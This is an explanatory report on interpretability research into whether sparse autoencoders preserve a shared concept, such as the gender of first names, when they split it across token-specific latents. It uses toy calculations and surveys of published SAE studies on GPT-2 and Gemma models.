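# Do sparse autoencoders recover a concept that is split across many token-specific latents?

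## What does it mean for a concept to be split across token-specific latents?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model. It rewrites each of the language model's internal states as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, and researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name. Some directions stand for broad subjects and others for a single word, so "Mary" and "Sarah" may each have their own. But there may be no direction for what the two names have in common, which is that English text mostly uses them for women. In that case, the concept is split across the directions for the individual names, and the question is whether researchers can still recover it from them.

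### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 entries. In the earliest layers, the vector mostly encodes which token it belongs to, and later layers add information from the surrounding text.

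An activation vector is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a concept might correspond to a direction in that space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the popularity of this idea to a 2013 finding about word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggests a single gender vector that turns one word of each pair into the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the general hypothesis as a sum:

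h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + …

Here h(x) is the activation vector for an input x, each w is the direction of one concept, and each ρ(x) is a number that measures how strongly that concept applies to x.

The hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. Lee and colleagues list gender among the concepts with evidence for the hypothesis, at the last layer of Llama 2 7B. They warn that such a result applies only to the model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept used. The evidence on Llama 2 came from noun pairs such as "king" and "queen", while other work on "gender" used sentences about nurses. A direction that separates "king" from "queen" may not be the one that separates "John" from "Mary", if one exists.

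Researchers usually test for such a direction with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a labelled property from activation vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) proposed this method. High accuracy on held-out examples shows that the property can be read linearly from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

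An SAE handles one activation vector x at a time, in two steps. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write them as follows:

f(x) = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f(x) + b_dec

The top line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset, and applies a function σ that sets many of the results to zero. The simplest such function, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The output f(x) is the code, a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero and never negative. Each position in the list is one latent, and a latent fires on a token when its number is above zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for a set of SAEs from Google, uses the word "latent" to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the "features" that the language model itself may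 contain.

The bottom line is the decoder, which builds the reconstruction x̂. Each column of the matrix W_dec belongs to one latent and is that latent's decoder direction, d. Written out, the reconstruction is a sum in which every active latent adds its own direction, scaled by its activation:

x̂ = f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + b_dec

In Gemma Scope 2 all decoder directions have length one, so the activation alone sets how much of a direction goes into the sum.

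Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a two-part loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f(x))

The left part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The right part is the sparsity penalty, which grows as the code becomes less sparse and is weighted by λ. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design, in which S is the sum of the activations. Gemma Scope 2 instead penalises the number of latents that fire, and some other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. No term in the loss measures meaning, so a latent for female names will appear only if it helps to lower the error or the penalty.

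An SAE's width is the number of latents it has, and its L0 is the average number of them that fire on one token. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Across that 128-fold range, the L0 stayed between about 35 and 44, while the average squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. The widest SAE therefore used roughly as many latents per token as the others, but drew them from a much larger set. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs with widths from about 16,000 to a million and target L0 values between 10 and 150.

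A wider SAE has more latents, so each can be more specific. In feature splitting, several specific latents in a wide SAE replace one general latent in a narrow one. Leask and colleagues cite an early case in which a latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as characters) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. In a related failure, feature absorption, the general latent remains but does not activate on the tokens that a specific latent now covers.

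In the extreme case of this process, a latent fires on only one word, and published SAEs do contain such latents. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked at the 20 tokens that activate each latent most. They counted a latent as single-token if its second-highest activation was at least 30% below its highest, if one word and its variants made up at least 60% of those 20 tokens, and if that word was complete rather than a fragment. In the twelve SAEs of GPT-2 Small, one per layer, 364 latents met these criteria, 91% of them in the first layer. That total equals 1.48% of the width of a single SAE, and the matching figures for the larger models Gemma 2 2B and 9B were 0.47% and 0.14%. With looser thresholds and word fragments allowed, the GPT-2 count rose to 7,171, so estimates of how common these latents are depend heavily on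 the definition. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, used a different measure and estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents in a GPT-2 Small SAE mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

First names make up a small share of single-token latents. Cho and colleagues categorized roughly 26,600 of these latents across six models, and proper nouns of all kinds made up 8.4%.

### Four names, two dictionaries

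In this report, the gender associated with a name means how often text uses the name for women and how often for men. Researchers usually approximate this with population records. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) used US Social Security data to label 470 first names "female" or "male" according to whether more or less than 50% of the people with each name were female. These labels describe names in one population and don't determine the gender of any individual. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that parents tend to give the names Andrea and Nicola to boys in Italy and to girls in Germany, and that such associations also change over time.

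Now suppose that a model represents four names, Mary, Sarah, John and David, by activation vectors of the form

x = s·g + 2u

where g is a gender direction, s is +1 for the two female names and −1 for the two male ones, and u is an identity direction that belongs to one name alone. All five directions (g and the four identity directions) have length one and are at right angles to each other. Written out, the vectors are:

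- Mary: g + 2u_Mary
- Sarah: g + 2u_Sarah
- John: −g + 2u_John
- David: −g + 2u_David

Each vector has a squared length of 1 + 4 = 5, of which identity accounts for four fifths and gender for one fifth.

Two different dictionaries, or sets of latents, reconstruct these vectors without error. The first, the shared dictionary, has six latents. Four are name latents, whose decoder directions are the identity directions u. The other two are a "female" latent with decoder direction g and a "male" latent with decoder direction −g. Every name activates two latents, its own name latent and one gender latent. On "Mary", the Mary latent fires at 2 and the female latent fires at 1, which gives the original vector, 2u_Mary + g.

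The names-only dictionary has just four latents, one for each name, with decoder direction

d = (s·g + 2u)/√5

Dividing by √5 gives the direction unit length. On "Mary", the Mary latent fires at √5, so its activation times its direction is again g + 2u_Mary. Each name activates only one latent. Because the reconstructions are identical and the code is sparser, the sparsity penalty favours the names-only dictionary.

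The encoder of the names-only dictionary can ignore gender. If the Mary latent's activation is √5/2 times the amount of u_Mary present, it fires at √5 on "Mary" and at zero on the other three names. Gender then enters the reconstruction only through the decoder, as a fixed part of what the latent adds when it fires.

The closest published parallel is an illustration by Leask and colleagues with coloured shapes. Three colour latents and three shape latents can describe a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can instead have nine latents, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. Merging colour and shape needs nine latents instead of six because any colour can go with any shape. In the example with names, each name comes with only one gender, so merging name and gender needs two fewer latents than keeping them separate.

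Real activations are messier than this example. An SAE with 24,576 latents on vectors of 768 entries cannot keep all its decoder directions at right angles, but a standard bound that Shi and colleagues review requires only a slight overlap, with a cosine of at least about 0.036 for the worst pair. The gender component also varies instead of staying at +1 or −1. An and colleagues found that a name's position along their gender direction shifts with the occupation in the sentence, towards the feminine side near "nurse" and towards the masculine side near "comedian".

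### Three meanings of "recover"

Whether an SAE "recovers" gender in this example depends on what "recovers" means, and researchers have used tests that correspond to three different meanings.

On one reading, an SAE recovers the concept only if it has a single latent that is active on female names and inactive on male names. The shared dictionary has such a latent, but the names-only dictionary does not, because its best candidates, the Mary latent and the Sarah latent, each miss half of the female names.

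The concept is readable from the code if a linear probe trained on the latent activations can predict it, using as many latents as it needs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) studies probes on SAE codes. The names-only dictionary passes this test easily, because a probe can add the activations of the Mary and Sarah latents, subtract those of the John and David latents, and read the gender from the sign of the result. This is weak evidence that the dictionary has recovered the concept. Since each name has its own latent, a probe could learn any of the 16 ways of sorting four names into two groups just as well, including groupings that correspond to nothing in the model. The probe works as a lookup table, so one trained only on Mary and John learns nothing about the latents for Sarah and David.

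The concept is readable from the decoder directions. This meaning concerns the vectors d, one for each name latent, so no text needs to pass through the model. In the names-only dictionary, the dot product of d with g is 1/√5, or about 0.45, for Mary and Sarah and −0.45 for John and David. All four vectors lie in the same space, so a direction found from some names can carry over to others. For example, the difference between the decoder directions of Mary and John estimates the gender direction. Its dot product is 0.4 with Sarah's decoder direction and −0.4 with David's, so it classifies both correctly. This meaning requires the direction to work on names that were not used to find it, because a classifier can fit any labels to a handful of orthogonal vectors.

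The answers can differ from one another. In the shared dictionary, the name latents' decoder directions are pure identity directions and have zero dot product with g, because the female and male latents hold all of the gender component. A dictionary can also omit the shared part entirely. Suppose an SAE has only four name latents, whose decoder directions are the pure identity directions u. Its reconstruction loses the gender component of every vector, which is a fifth of the squared length, but a probe trained on those names can still read each name's gender from the code. The table compares this identity-only dictionary with the other two.

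| Dictionary | One latent fires for gender | Readable from the code | Readable from the name latents' decoder directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (six latents) | Yes | Yes, also for new names | No |
| Names-only (four latents) | No | Only for names in the probe's training data | Yes, also for new names |
| Identity-only (four latents, inexact) | No | Only for names in the probe's training data | No |

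None of the three meanings concerns how the language model uses gender. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. They place the claims that a decoder can read the feature's value and that its direction is known below the claim that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour, which requires an experiment on the model itself. The names-only dictionary would put the same gender component into Mary's decoder direction whether or not later layers of the model used it.

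## Why does training give single tokens their own latents?

In the four-name example, the names-only dictionary is sparser than the shared one, so all the common ways of enforcing sparsity favor it.

### The cost of a separate gender latent

The table gives the summed activation for each name in the three dictionaries. It is 2 + 1 = 3 for the shared dictionary and √5, or about 2.24, for the names-only one.

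| Dictionary | Active latents per name | Summed activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Names-only | 1 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Identity-only | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Merging reduces summed activation for any two components at right angles. If their lengths are a and b, separate latents have a summed activation of a + b, while a merged latent has an activation of √(a² + b²). This is always less, because the hypotenuse of a right triangle is shorter than the other two sides combined. If an SAE penalises the number of active latents instead, merging reduces that number from two to one. An SAE that keeps only the k largest activations has no such penalty, but merging frees one of its k places for another part of the vector.

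Leaving gender out altogether does not help, because at any given activation a name latent has a lower error when its decoder direction includes the gender component. The identity-only dictionary has the lowest summed activation, but reducing the activation of the names-only "Mary" latent from √5 to 2 matches it with an error of only about 0.06.

Once every name has its own latent, a gender latent would not improve the reconstruction of names and would only raise the sparsity penalty. In a real model, it might still improve reconstruction elsewhere or in some contexts, because words such as "she" can carry gender without a name, and An and colleagues found that a name's gender component shifts with the occupation in the sentence. A general gender latent could therefore remain and activate on pronouns but not on names, which would be feature absorption.

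Soon after SAEs were first used on language models, Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024) that a penalty on summed activation may lead an SAE to learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves, and to miss some rarer features. A commenter on Till's post described a trade-off between reducing error by learning a rare feature and reducing activation by merging a common combination. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* followed up Till's question with small artificial datasets and found merged latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same incentive.

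A missing gender latent is therefore poor evidence about the language model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", such as a general concept with specific cases under it. Feature splitting may therefore come from the method, and does not show that networks fail to encode hierarchies. A low training loss does not guarantee meaningful latents either. Shi and colleagues describe a distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined error and penalty than the best possible dictionary of two.

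### When names have to share

The comparison changes when there are fewer latents than names. Suppose the four names are equally common, the SAE has only two latents, and the penalty is small. If one latent covers Mary and the other covers Sarah, the SAE doesn't reconstruct John or David at all. John and David each have a squared error of 5, so the average over the four names is 2.5.

A better use of the two latents is one for each gender. The female latent has the decoder direction

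d = (g + u_Mary + u_Sarah)/√3

and the male latent has the matching direction with −g. On "Mary", the female latent fires at √3 and adds g + u_Mary + u_Sarah. This gets the gender component right and blurs the identity, for a squared error of 2. The same holds for the other names, so sharing lowers the average error from 2.5 to 2.

The two names can share a latent here because they have a component in common. If one latent covered Mary and John equally, their gender components would cancel and the error would be 3 on each name, which is worse on average than covering just one of them. A narrow SAE can therefore have a latent for female names simply because grouping names by gender keeps the error low.

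Such a latent mixes gender with the identities of individual names. With two names, identity makes up two thirds of the squared length of g + u_Mary + u_Sarah. With a hundred female names built in the same way, the share would be only about 4%. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE merges components of features when it has fewer latents than there are underlying features and those features are correlated. They attribute this to the reconstruction error and think that SAEs trained on language models almost certainly meet both conditions. A narrow SAE may therefore show a shared concept more visibly than a wide one but still distort its direction.

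The number of active latents per token (L0) matters as well as the width. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) studied BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average L0 over a batch of tokens. When L0 was too low, the SAEs mixed correlated features because this improved reconstruction. They also mixed features when L0 was too high. The paper concludes that L0 is too low in most commonly used SAEs, so an SAE may merge a name with its gender partly because of the L0 that researchers chose.

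Names also differ in how common they are. If the SAE had three latents for the four names, two names of the same gender would have to share one. Sharing adds error every time one of those names occurs, so total error is lowest when the rarer pair shares a latent and each of the more common names has its own.

### Common tokens dominate training

In the toy calculation, token identity is the largest part of each vector. Dooms and Wilhelm tested how far this holds for real activations. They ran about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens through several language models and compared the final activation vector with the vectors that single tokens produce on their own. At every layer of every model, the closest match in the whole vocabulary (about 256,000 tokens for Gemma 2B) was the prompt's last token or a spelling variant of it in more than 20% of cases.

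Wilhelm and Dooms' discussion of the work reports a later measurement suggesting that token identity is even easier to read than this. They modified SAEs to store one learned vector for every token, and the stored vector closest to an activation identified the last token 98% of the time at layer 5 of GPT-2 Small and 88% of the time at layer 10. An SAE cannot reconstruct such activations well without reconstructing the token information in them.

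Training also includes some tokens far more often than others. SAEs train on running text, so each occurrence of a word is another training example. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, Dooms and Wilhelm found about 2,000 short token sequences that could outnumber others by more than a million to one. Reconstructing these sequences precisely lowers an SAE's average error more than reconstructing rare ones equally well. Consistent with this, they measured lower reconstruction error for more common single tokens at layers 5, 8 and 11. Common sequences also activated fewer latents. The most common tokens tended to have their own latent, while less common tokens shared one with tokens of similar meaning, much as in the three-latent example.

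Dooms and Wilhelm then asked how many existing latents respond to a token without any context. They used Joseph Bloom's published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, where the activations already contain a good deal of context. Of its latents, 76% responded to at least one lone token. They used these responses to predict which tokens would activate each latent in ordinary text. For 39% of the latents that responded to a lone token, the prediction matched the strongest response in that text, and for 66% it matched at least one response. These are about 30% and 50% of all latents in the SAE.

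A latent that responds to a token on its own may respond to many different tokens, so 76% is an upper limit on the share of latents that are token-specific. The researchers sorted the first 21 latents of the same SAE by hand. Nine represented one token each, including "told", "example" and the fragment "Ste", and four represented small groups, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

The strongest support for their explanation comes from an SAE with an added lookup table that supplied a vector for each token. Under 5% of this SAE's latents activated strongly on any token on its own. Without the table, ordinary latents had apparently been supplying those token vectors.

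### What single-token latents look like

Cho and colleagues conducted the largest survey of these latents, covering 3.9 million latents in six language models and three families of SAEs. They measure each latent's gap ratio, which is the drop from its highest activation to its second-highest, divided by the highest. They also measure its lexical purity, which is the share of its 20 top tokens that are forms of one word.

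The survey's figure of 1.48% for GPT-2 Small divides the number of single-token latents in twelve SAEs by the width of one SAE. Single-token latents make up 0.12% of all 294,912 latents in the twelve SAEs, though they make up 1.35% of those in the first layer. The looser count of 7,171 is likewise 29.2% of one SAE's width but only 2.4% of all the latents examined.

Most of the difference between the strict and loose counts comes from requiring a complete word. Raising the gap threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 and the purity threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the count from 7,171 to 4,227, and the complete-word rule then reduces it to 364. The thresholds separate single-token latents from broader ones. The complete-word rule removes latents that fire on a piece of a word, even though they may be just as specific.

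The gap ratio can also exclude very clear cases. The required purity of 0.6 means that at least 12 of the 20 tokens are forms of the same word, so the two highest activations can both come from that word. One latent in the survey had a purity of 1.00 for "follow" and its variants, so its gap of 0.40 must be between two forms of "follow". A latent that fired equally strongly on every "Mary" would have a gap near zero and be excluded.

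Different criteria probably explain a disagreement about layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Cho and colleagues count one single-token latent there, while Dooms and Wilhelm found nine among the first 21 latents of an SAE from the same published series. The concentration of these latents in the first layer may also partly reflect the criteria. Neither the 0.12% nor Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate of 35% to 45% for token reconstruction should be treated as a general rate.

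For other parts of the survey, Cho and colleagues used a second detection method, which compares decoder directions with token embeddings, the model's input vectors for tokens. It selects a latent if the gap between its best and second-best token matches is larger than the gap for 99% of the latents in that layer. Most SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had between 0.92% and 0.99% single-token latents by this method. The agreement between designs means little, because the method can select at most about 1% of the latents in any layer.

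#### Their decoder directions

The decoder directions provide evidence that does not depend on activations. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the average cosine similarity between the directions of two single-token latents was 0.103, compared with 0.022 for other latents. Cho and colleagues describe this as 4.7 times tighter clustering, though a typical pair with a cosine of 0.103 is still nearly perpendicular.

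This average cannot show whether the directions contain gender. A component shared by all the words would raise the average, but one that points in opposite directions for male and female names could lower it. In the names-only dictionary, the cosine is 0.2 between Mary and Sarah and −0.2 between Mary and John, and the average over all six pairs is slightly below zero.

The decoder directions of single-token latents also resemble the input embeddings of their tokens. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other latents. The researchers also multiplied each decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token. The latent's own token scored highest for 89% of single-token latents and 12% of the others.

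#### What happens without them

Cho and colleagues then tested whether removing a single-token latent changes the model's output. Wherever the latent was active, they subtracted its activation times its decoder direction from the model's activation vector and ran the later layers as usual. They measured the change in the model's score for the latent's own token and compared it with the effect of removing other latents of similar activation strength.

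Single-token latents lowered the score significantly more than the controls in 178 of 208 layer conditions, across seven pairings of a model with a set of SAEs. All 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B showed this difference, but only 9 of 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B did with one family of SAEs. Decoder directions might have this effect simply because they resemble an embedding, so the researchers also compared the latents with the most similar ordinary directions available. The difference remained significant in eight of the nine layers tested.

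Many of the effects are small. The median change in the score was −0.0024 for Gemma 2 2B with Google's SAEs and −0.37 for Llama 3.1 8B. Among latents for proper nouns, the mean change was −0.070, and only 13% of them changed the score by more than 0.1. The effects also vary by SAE family. In the two models with LlamaScope SAEs, the token's rank among all possible next tokens stayed within twice its earlier value for 96% to 98% of latents, even where the score fell. With Google's SAEs on Gemma 2, the figure was 62% to 71%.

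These experiments show that the directions carry information about the token that affects the output. They measure only the score of the latent's own token, so they do not test whether the directions also carry information about gender. Removing a "Mary" latent could lower the score for "Mary" whether or not it changed the score for "she".

#### Which tokens get one

In the survey, the link between a token's frequency and having its own latent was not simple. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, two thirds of single-token latents were for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, compared with 27% of other latents. Only 5.7% were for more common tokens. Cho and colleagues suggest that rare tokens have to share latents, while the model represents very common function words mainly through context. The proper nouns with single-token latents in GPT-2 ranked between about 1,200th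 and 4,500th, within the 1,000th to 10,000th range. Common first names are therefore good candidates for their own latents, more so than rare names.

### From female names to single names

If shared latents come from a lack of room, specific ones should replace them as an SAE gets wider. Dooms and Wilhelm found this pattern in SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Small SAEs had little room for individual tokens, medium ones had latents that each covered several tokens, and large ones had latents for specific tokens. The strict count by Cho and colleagues also rises with width, from 0.8% at four times the length of the activation vector to 1.48% at 32 times. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), an earlier set of SAEs from Google, latents fired less often as width increased.

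For example, a weekday latent in an SAE with 768 latents split into separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in an SAE with 49,152, according to a comment on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*.

Joseph Bloom's *Feature Splitting SAEs*, a series for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, shows how latents for first names change across the same range of widths. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, lists how often each one fires in about 3.1 million tokens of web text and which next tokens its decoder direction promotes most. At width 768, a latent labeled "names of individuals" fires on 3.6% of tokens. The label doesn't mention gender, but the token the latent promotes most is "herself", and "Louise", "Anne" and "Marie" are also near the top.

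At width 1,536, Neuronpedia lists a latent for female names and pronouns, such as "Sophie", "Sarah" and "she". It fires on 1.5% of tokens. A latent at width 3,072 fires on 0.53% of tokens. Neuronpedia describes this latent as responding to "a specific female individual", but it still promotes "herself" and "husband".

Latents for single names appear in the wider SAEs. At width 24,576, Neuronpedia has one for "Sarah" that fires on 0.023% of tokens. At width 49,152, one for "Teresa" fires on 0.004% and one for "Julia" fires on 0.002%, or roughly 60 of the 3.1 million tokens. Some male names also have their own latents, such as "Joe" at width 12,288 and "Jerry" at width 49,152.

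This sequence fits feature splitting but does not prove it, because similar labels do not show that one latent turned into the others. The labels are also rough, since language models write them. For one latent in layer 2, Neuronpedia lists the label "female names" from one model and "names or titles of individuals" from another, but the tokens the latent promotes most are mainly surnames, such as "Moore" and "Carter".

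*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting more systematically, using the first letter of a word as the concept. It trains linear probes on the k most useful latents, for increasing values of k. In one SAE, the probe for L was much more accurate with two latents than with one, which indicates that the concept had split between them. For N, a second latent made little difference. The same test on female names would show how many latents a probe needs at each SAE width.

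Wide SAEs do not always lose the general latent. In layer 8, an SAE of width 24,576 has a latent for women as a topic, according to Neuronpedia, but the top ten tokens it promotes include words such as "empowerment" and "reproductive" and no first names. In layer 11, an SAE of the same width has a latent labeled "female names" that fires on 0.22% of tokens, according to Neuronpedia, which also has a second entry with that label for a latent that fires on 0.13%. Both promote "Marie", "Louise" and "Lynn". These are common middle names, so the latents may help the model predict what follows a woman's first name. If so, a shared latent would be more efficient than separate name latents, because the task is the same for many names.

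The single-name latents promote different tokens. The top ten tokens for "Teresa" on Neuronpedia include "Marie", "Anne" and "herself". Neuronpedia lists "Child" and "Roberts", the surnames of two famous Julias, for "Julia", but "herself" is not in the top ten.

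## Does the shared concept remain inside the token-specific directions?

A list of ten promoted tokens can easily miss gender, because a name latent's decoder direction must also encode everything else about the name. Probing the model's activations is a more precise way to start. If a probe can recover the gender of "Mary" from the activation vector, and the SAE reconstructs that part of the vector accurately, then some part of the SAE must supply the gender information. If the "Mary" latent contributes most of that reconstruction, the information is probably in its decoder direction.

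### The reconstruction argument

Let w be the weights of a linear probe for gender, so that the dot product w·x is high on female names and low on male ones. An activation vector always equals its reconstruction plus an error, e = x − x̂. Taking the dot product of w with each part gives

w·x = f₁(x)·(w·d₁) + f₂(x)·(w·d₂) + … + w·b_dec + w·e

This equation holds exactly for every SAE and every w. It divides the probe's reading into a contribution from each active latent, a constant from the decoder bias b_dec, and a contribution from the error. Each latent contributes its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with w. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) use this sum in *Decodability is Not Causality* to work out which latents a probe reads.

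Suppose that on "Mary" the error term is close to zero and the "Mary" latent provides nearly all of the sum over latents. That latent then contributes about w·x − w·b_dec. A direction at right angles to w would contribute nothing, so the "Mary" latent's decoder direction must have a component along w, even if the SAE has no latent for gender.

The names-only dictionary in the four-name example preserves the gender component. If w = g, the correct reading is 1 for Mary and −1 for John. The "Mary" latent fires at √5 and its decoder direction has a dot product of 1/√5 with g, so it contributes 1. The "John" latent also fires at √5, but its dot product with g is −1/√5, so it contributes −1. Each direction's cosine with g is only 0.45 in size, because identity takes up most of the direction, but multiplying by the activation restores the full gender component.

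The cosine could be much smaller without any loss of gender information. If the identity component were eight units long instead of two, the cosine would fall to 1/√65, or about 0.12, but the activation would rise to √65, so their product would still be 1. A low cosine between a name latent and a gender probe is therefore weak evidence that the latent lacks gender information, although researchers still have to show that the cosine is larger than chance.

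Ranking latents by w·d alone ignores how strongly they fire. Tiwari and colleagues compared rankings with and without activations, using a truthfulness probe on Gemma 2 9B. Removing the 16 latents with the largest w·d changed the model's true-or-false answer on 6.1% of statements. Removing 16 latents chosen using both w·d and activations changed it on 17.6%.

Training also favors putting gender into the decoder direction of a latent that fires on only one name. Let r be what remains of x after subtracting the bias and the contributions of all other latents. On each occurrence of the name, the squared error is

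‖r − f·d‖² = ‖r‖² − 2f·(r·d) + f²

for a decoder direction d of length one. Only the middle term depends on where d points, so the best d points along the sum of f·r over all occurrences. If r has a gender component that does not average out to zero, d has one too, however small it is. This assumes that training finds the best decoder for the given activations, and a real SAE only approximates it.

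### Where else gender could be

The argument depends on the "Mary" latent providing most of the sum, but dozens of other latents may fire at the same time. One might be a latent for female names, as in the shared dictionary, where the name latents contribute nothing to the gender reading. Others might respond to earlier words in the sentence, such as "her".

A name latent also can't easily represent changes with context, such as the shifts with occupation that An and colleagues found. Suppose the gender component for Mary is 1.3 near "nurse" and 0.7 near "comedian", and the "Mary" latent's activation depends only on identity. The latent then adds the same amount of gender in both sentences, ideally 1. The remaining +0.3 or −0.3 must come from other latents or end up in the reconstruction error. At best, the latent's decoder direction represents the name's typical gender.

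The decoder bias b_dec is the same for every token, so it cancels in any comparison between two names, but it can still shift the zero point. If b_dec contained −g, the "John" latent would need no gender component, and the "Mary" latent would need 2g to move from −g to g. A test that expected male names to point along −g would miss the "John" latent, but the difference between the two latents would still be the correct 2g.

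Gender could also be missing from the reconstruction. The identity-only dictionary loses all of it, yet each of its reconstructions has a cosine of 0.89 with the original vector. Tiwari and colleagues report the same average cosine for the SAE they used on Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE could therefore have lost a concept despite the good overall match, though the cosine does not show that it did.

An SAE can leave out a concept with very little increase in reconstruction error. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) explains that the squared error from a missing direction depends on the variance of the activations along it. Suppose 1% of tokens are first names, built as in the example, and the vectors of all tokens have a squared length of 5. Leaving gender out of every name would raise the average squared error by 0.01, which is 0.2% of the squared length, so an SAE could reconstruct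 the other 99.8% and still have no gender component on names.

Deshpande also proves that reconstruction error and sparsity together do not determine what a probe can read from the reconstruction. The proof constructs two reconstructions of the same data with equal squared error and one active latent per input, but one preserves the first coordinate better and the other preserves the second better. Deshpande then trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with an added loss term that penalizes lost linear readings. This reduced the distortion, averaged over many possible readings, by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing reconstruction error. Ordinary training had therefore lost readable information that it could have kept at the same error.

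This problem is less serious for a name with its own latent, because that latent's direction can include gender without requiring an extra latent or extra activation. If a name is too rare to have its own latent, an SAE might represent it with a general latent for first names, in which the female and male components largely cancel.

### What SAEs leave in the error

Overall accuracy can be especially misleading when one direction dominates the activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found models in which a few extremely large values put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE could then explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction. We could learn almost nothing about gender from the 99.96% figure unless gender lay along the dominant direction.

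In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. The other 91% were not necessarily lost, because a feature without a matching latent can still be part of other latents' decoder directions, as gender is in the names-only dictionary.

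In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted linear maps from activation vectors to SAE errors, using 150,000 activations for each fit and about 97,000 others for testing. Across Gemma 2 SAEs of different widths and L0 values, the maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. They would predict almost none if the errors were random noise. The researchers conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces of the activations.

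Reconstructions that point in the right direction but are too short could explain some of this predictability, but not all of it. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals. If this were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine near 1, but the cosine was about 0.5. The predictable share of the error fell as width and L0 increased, which suggests that larger and less sparse SAEs learn some of the missing directions.

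In the first few layers, where Cho and colleagues found most of their single-token latents, token identity predicted the size of the reconstruction error better than a linear probe on the activations did. Some tokens are therefore harder to reconstruct than others in those layers. A test for gender would need to measure the error on names, because an average over all text could hide a large error on a few of them.

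These measurements do not identify the concepts in the error, and a probe may be able to read a concept from the error even when the SAE has reconstructed most of it. Suppose every latent in the names-only dictionary fired at 90% of its correct strength. The error on "Mary" would be 0.1·(g + 2u_Mary), and a probe could read gender from it perfectly, although the reconstruction contained 90% of the gender component. The share of the probe's reading that comes from the error, w·e divided by w·x, would be only 10%. If that share were large for a gender probe, the reconstruction argument would not apply, because most of the signal would not be in any decoder direction.

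How much worse a probe performs on SAE reconstructions can depend on the test data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, once on the original activations and once on SAE reconstructions. On new prompts of the same kind as the training data, the probe on reconstructions scored only 0.0018 lower, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On other kinds of prompts, including unfamiliar attempts to get around the model's safeguards, it scored 0.048 lower. After the team trained the SAE further on chat data, the gap was still 0.039. The reconstructions had lost information that mattered mainly for generalizing to other kinds of prompts, so a test on names should include names the probe did not see in training.

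*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* reports a less favorable case, in which the concept was whether a document had been part of a model's fine-tuning data. A detector trained on the error outperformed one trained on the reconstruction in all ten pairings of a model with an SAE. Membership in a training set is probably a fainter signal than the gender of a common name, so this result is a reason for caution more than a prediction about gender. Clearly, reconstructions vary in how much of a concept they retain, so researchers would have to measure this for gender separately.

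### Absorption in a toy model

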